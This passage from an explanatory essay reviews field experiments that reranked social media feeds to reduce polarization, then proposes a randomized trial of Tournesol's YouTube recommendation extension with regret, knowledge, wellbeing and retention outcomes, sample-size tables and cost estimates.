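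In Stray and colleagues' trial, the combined measure of polarization fell by only 0.027 SD. This measure was one of ten main outcomes, and the drop was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, so by itself it could plausibly be a fluke. The similar result on X makes that less likely. Two of the algorithms, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042 SD) and "Add News" (0.044 SD), also had significant effects on their own.

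The effect of these changes on how much people use a platform is less clear. An earlier version of *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. However, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they did see. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a platform can make its feed calmer without reducing how much people use it.

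The larger trial's results from X are more encouraging for a company, since people spent more time on X with a feed that X hadn't designed. X's own ranking evidently wasn't the best even for keeping people on the site. On Facebook, the new algorithms reduced use, as one would expect if Facebook was already good at maximizing it.

Stray and colleagues also found that people reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that bad news and surprising opinions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts came from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow and may have displaced posts they valued. Tournesol's extension could have the same problem, since it also shows people videos from unfamiliar channels. Given the Bluesky result, the loss may be avoidable, but Bluesky's users lean left and may have been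 unusually glad of a quieter feed after that election.

These trials show that outsiders can change a feed, measure how the change affects people, and find effects that a platform might care about. They provide little evidence of how well judges' comparisons would work. A language model can recognize an insult fairly easily, whereas Tournesol's scores depend on whether volunteers can recognize a video worth recommending.

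### Outcomes that would count as an improvement

A trial of recommendations also needs to measure outcomes that could show whether people spent their time better. Four outcomes would be more informative than polarization and minutes of use, which can't show this.

To measure later regret, researchers could ask participants about a video they watched two days earlier and whether they wish they had spent the time on something else. By then, participants have less reason to defend their choice than they would right after making it. The software should pick the video from everything the participant watched, not only the recommended videos, because a good recommendation helps partly by replacing something worse. None of the three field experiments appears to have measured regret this way.

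**Knowledge.** If judges favor reliable videos, people who watch those videos should know more. Stray and colleagues tested a similar effect with the Add News algorithm, which filled up to 15% of people's feeds with news from credible sources, and found no significant improvement in their knowledge of the news. People may have scrolled past the stories, or the quiz may have covered different stories. In a trial of Tournesol, the quiz should therefore cover the same subjects as the recommended videos, such as vaccines, and researchers should check who watched those videos.

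**Wellbeing.** Standard questionnaires ask people how satisfied or anxious they are. These measures matter, but recommendations are a small part of most people's lives, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing with over 9,000 participants. A smaller trial probably wouldn't find one either, but that wouldn't be evidence that the recommendations do no harm.

**Continued use.** Uninstalling the extension is a bad sign, because people stop using recommendations they find useless. Continued use is weaker evidence of a benefit. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026), from a publishers' trade body, describes a study in which people who moved from a chronological feed to X's algorithm were more likely to keep up or increase their use. The algorithm also showed them more political posts and fewer posts from news organizations. They may have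 enjoyed the feed, or they may have kept using it on impulse.

Measuring regret alongside continued use would help to distinguish these cases. If people watch more and regret less, the recommender has probably improved.

### A trial for Tournesol

No published trial appears to have measured Tournesol's effect on its users. In 2023 the project's team listed measuring its impact as future work. Comparing existing users with other people wouldn't help much, because anyone who installs the extension probably liked science videos already.

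A trial is feasible, since Tournesol has an extension and other researchers have worked out how to run this kind of experiment. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide by Piccardi and others, describes how an extension can read a feed, find the posts that matter for the experiment, and move them, rewrite them or insert new ones.

The researchers should recruit people who have never used Tournesol and often watch YouTube on a computer, because the extension can't change what they see in YouTube's phone app. Everyone would install a version that records what they watch. After two weeks without changes, the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three groups:

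| Group | Added to the top of the YouTube home page |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Random row | Videos drawn at random from those Tournesol's contributors have compared |
| Tournesol row | Videos with high global scores, in the same languages and on the same subjects as the random row |

Comparing the Tournesol row with the control group would show how the extension affects people, and comparing it with the random row would show whether the scores add anything. The second comparison matters because contributors mostly compare good videos. If both rows worked equally well, volunteers could just list videos they liked instead of comparing them.

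The trial's size depends on the smallest effect it needs to detect. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations.

| Effect (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.03 | About 17,800 |

A trial needs fewer people if it also measures outcomes beforehand. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, it needs about half as many. This helps explain how Stray and colleagues could detect an effect below 0.03 SD with fewer than 10,000 people.

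Three groups of 400 would be a reasonable start, with regret as the main outcome. Such a trial could detect an effect of 0.2 SD, but only if most people used the row. If one person in ten watched anything from it, and those people benefited by 0.2 SD, the average benefit would be 0.02 SD and each group would need 40,000 people. Leaving out the people who ignored the row would undermine the randomization, because those who use it are likely to differ from those who don't. A better plan would be to run a small pilot first and make the row more prominent if hardly anyone clicks on it.

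Six months would be long enough for the novelty to wear off, since Stray and colleagues say users generally take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm. The extension could ask about regret once a week, and participants could answer the knowledge and wellbeing questions at the start, after three months and at the end. In the last month, the researchers could stop paying people to keep the extension and see who uninstalls it.

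Keeping people until the end may be the hardest part. In Stray and colleagues' trial, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the final survey got 3,739 responses. At that rate, Tournesol would need about 5,500 installations to get 1,200 final responses. The weekly questions would still provide data on people who left early, and a larger payment for the last survey would probably persuade more people to stay until the end.

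Recruiting and paying participants to test one algorithm costs about $50,000, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's announcement of the competition, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024). Testing two kinds of row might therefore cost around $100,000, which would be a lot for a small association of volunteers but not for a research funder or a platform.

Even a successful trial would not measure much of what Tournesol asks its judges to consider. They say which videos should reach a wide audience, and some of the benefit may go to people who never see the videos. For example, a viewer who learns how to use painkillers safely may tell her father. Creators might also make better videos if enough viewers used the scores, but creators won't change their videos for 400 people.

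Randomizing whole universities would capture more of this, because students with the extension would mostly know others who had it. But students at the same university are similar, so adding more of them provides less new information than adding another university. The trial would therefore need dozens of universities. Tournesol hasn't yet tested its recommendations on any randomly assigned group.
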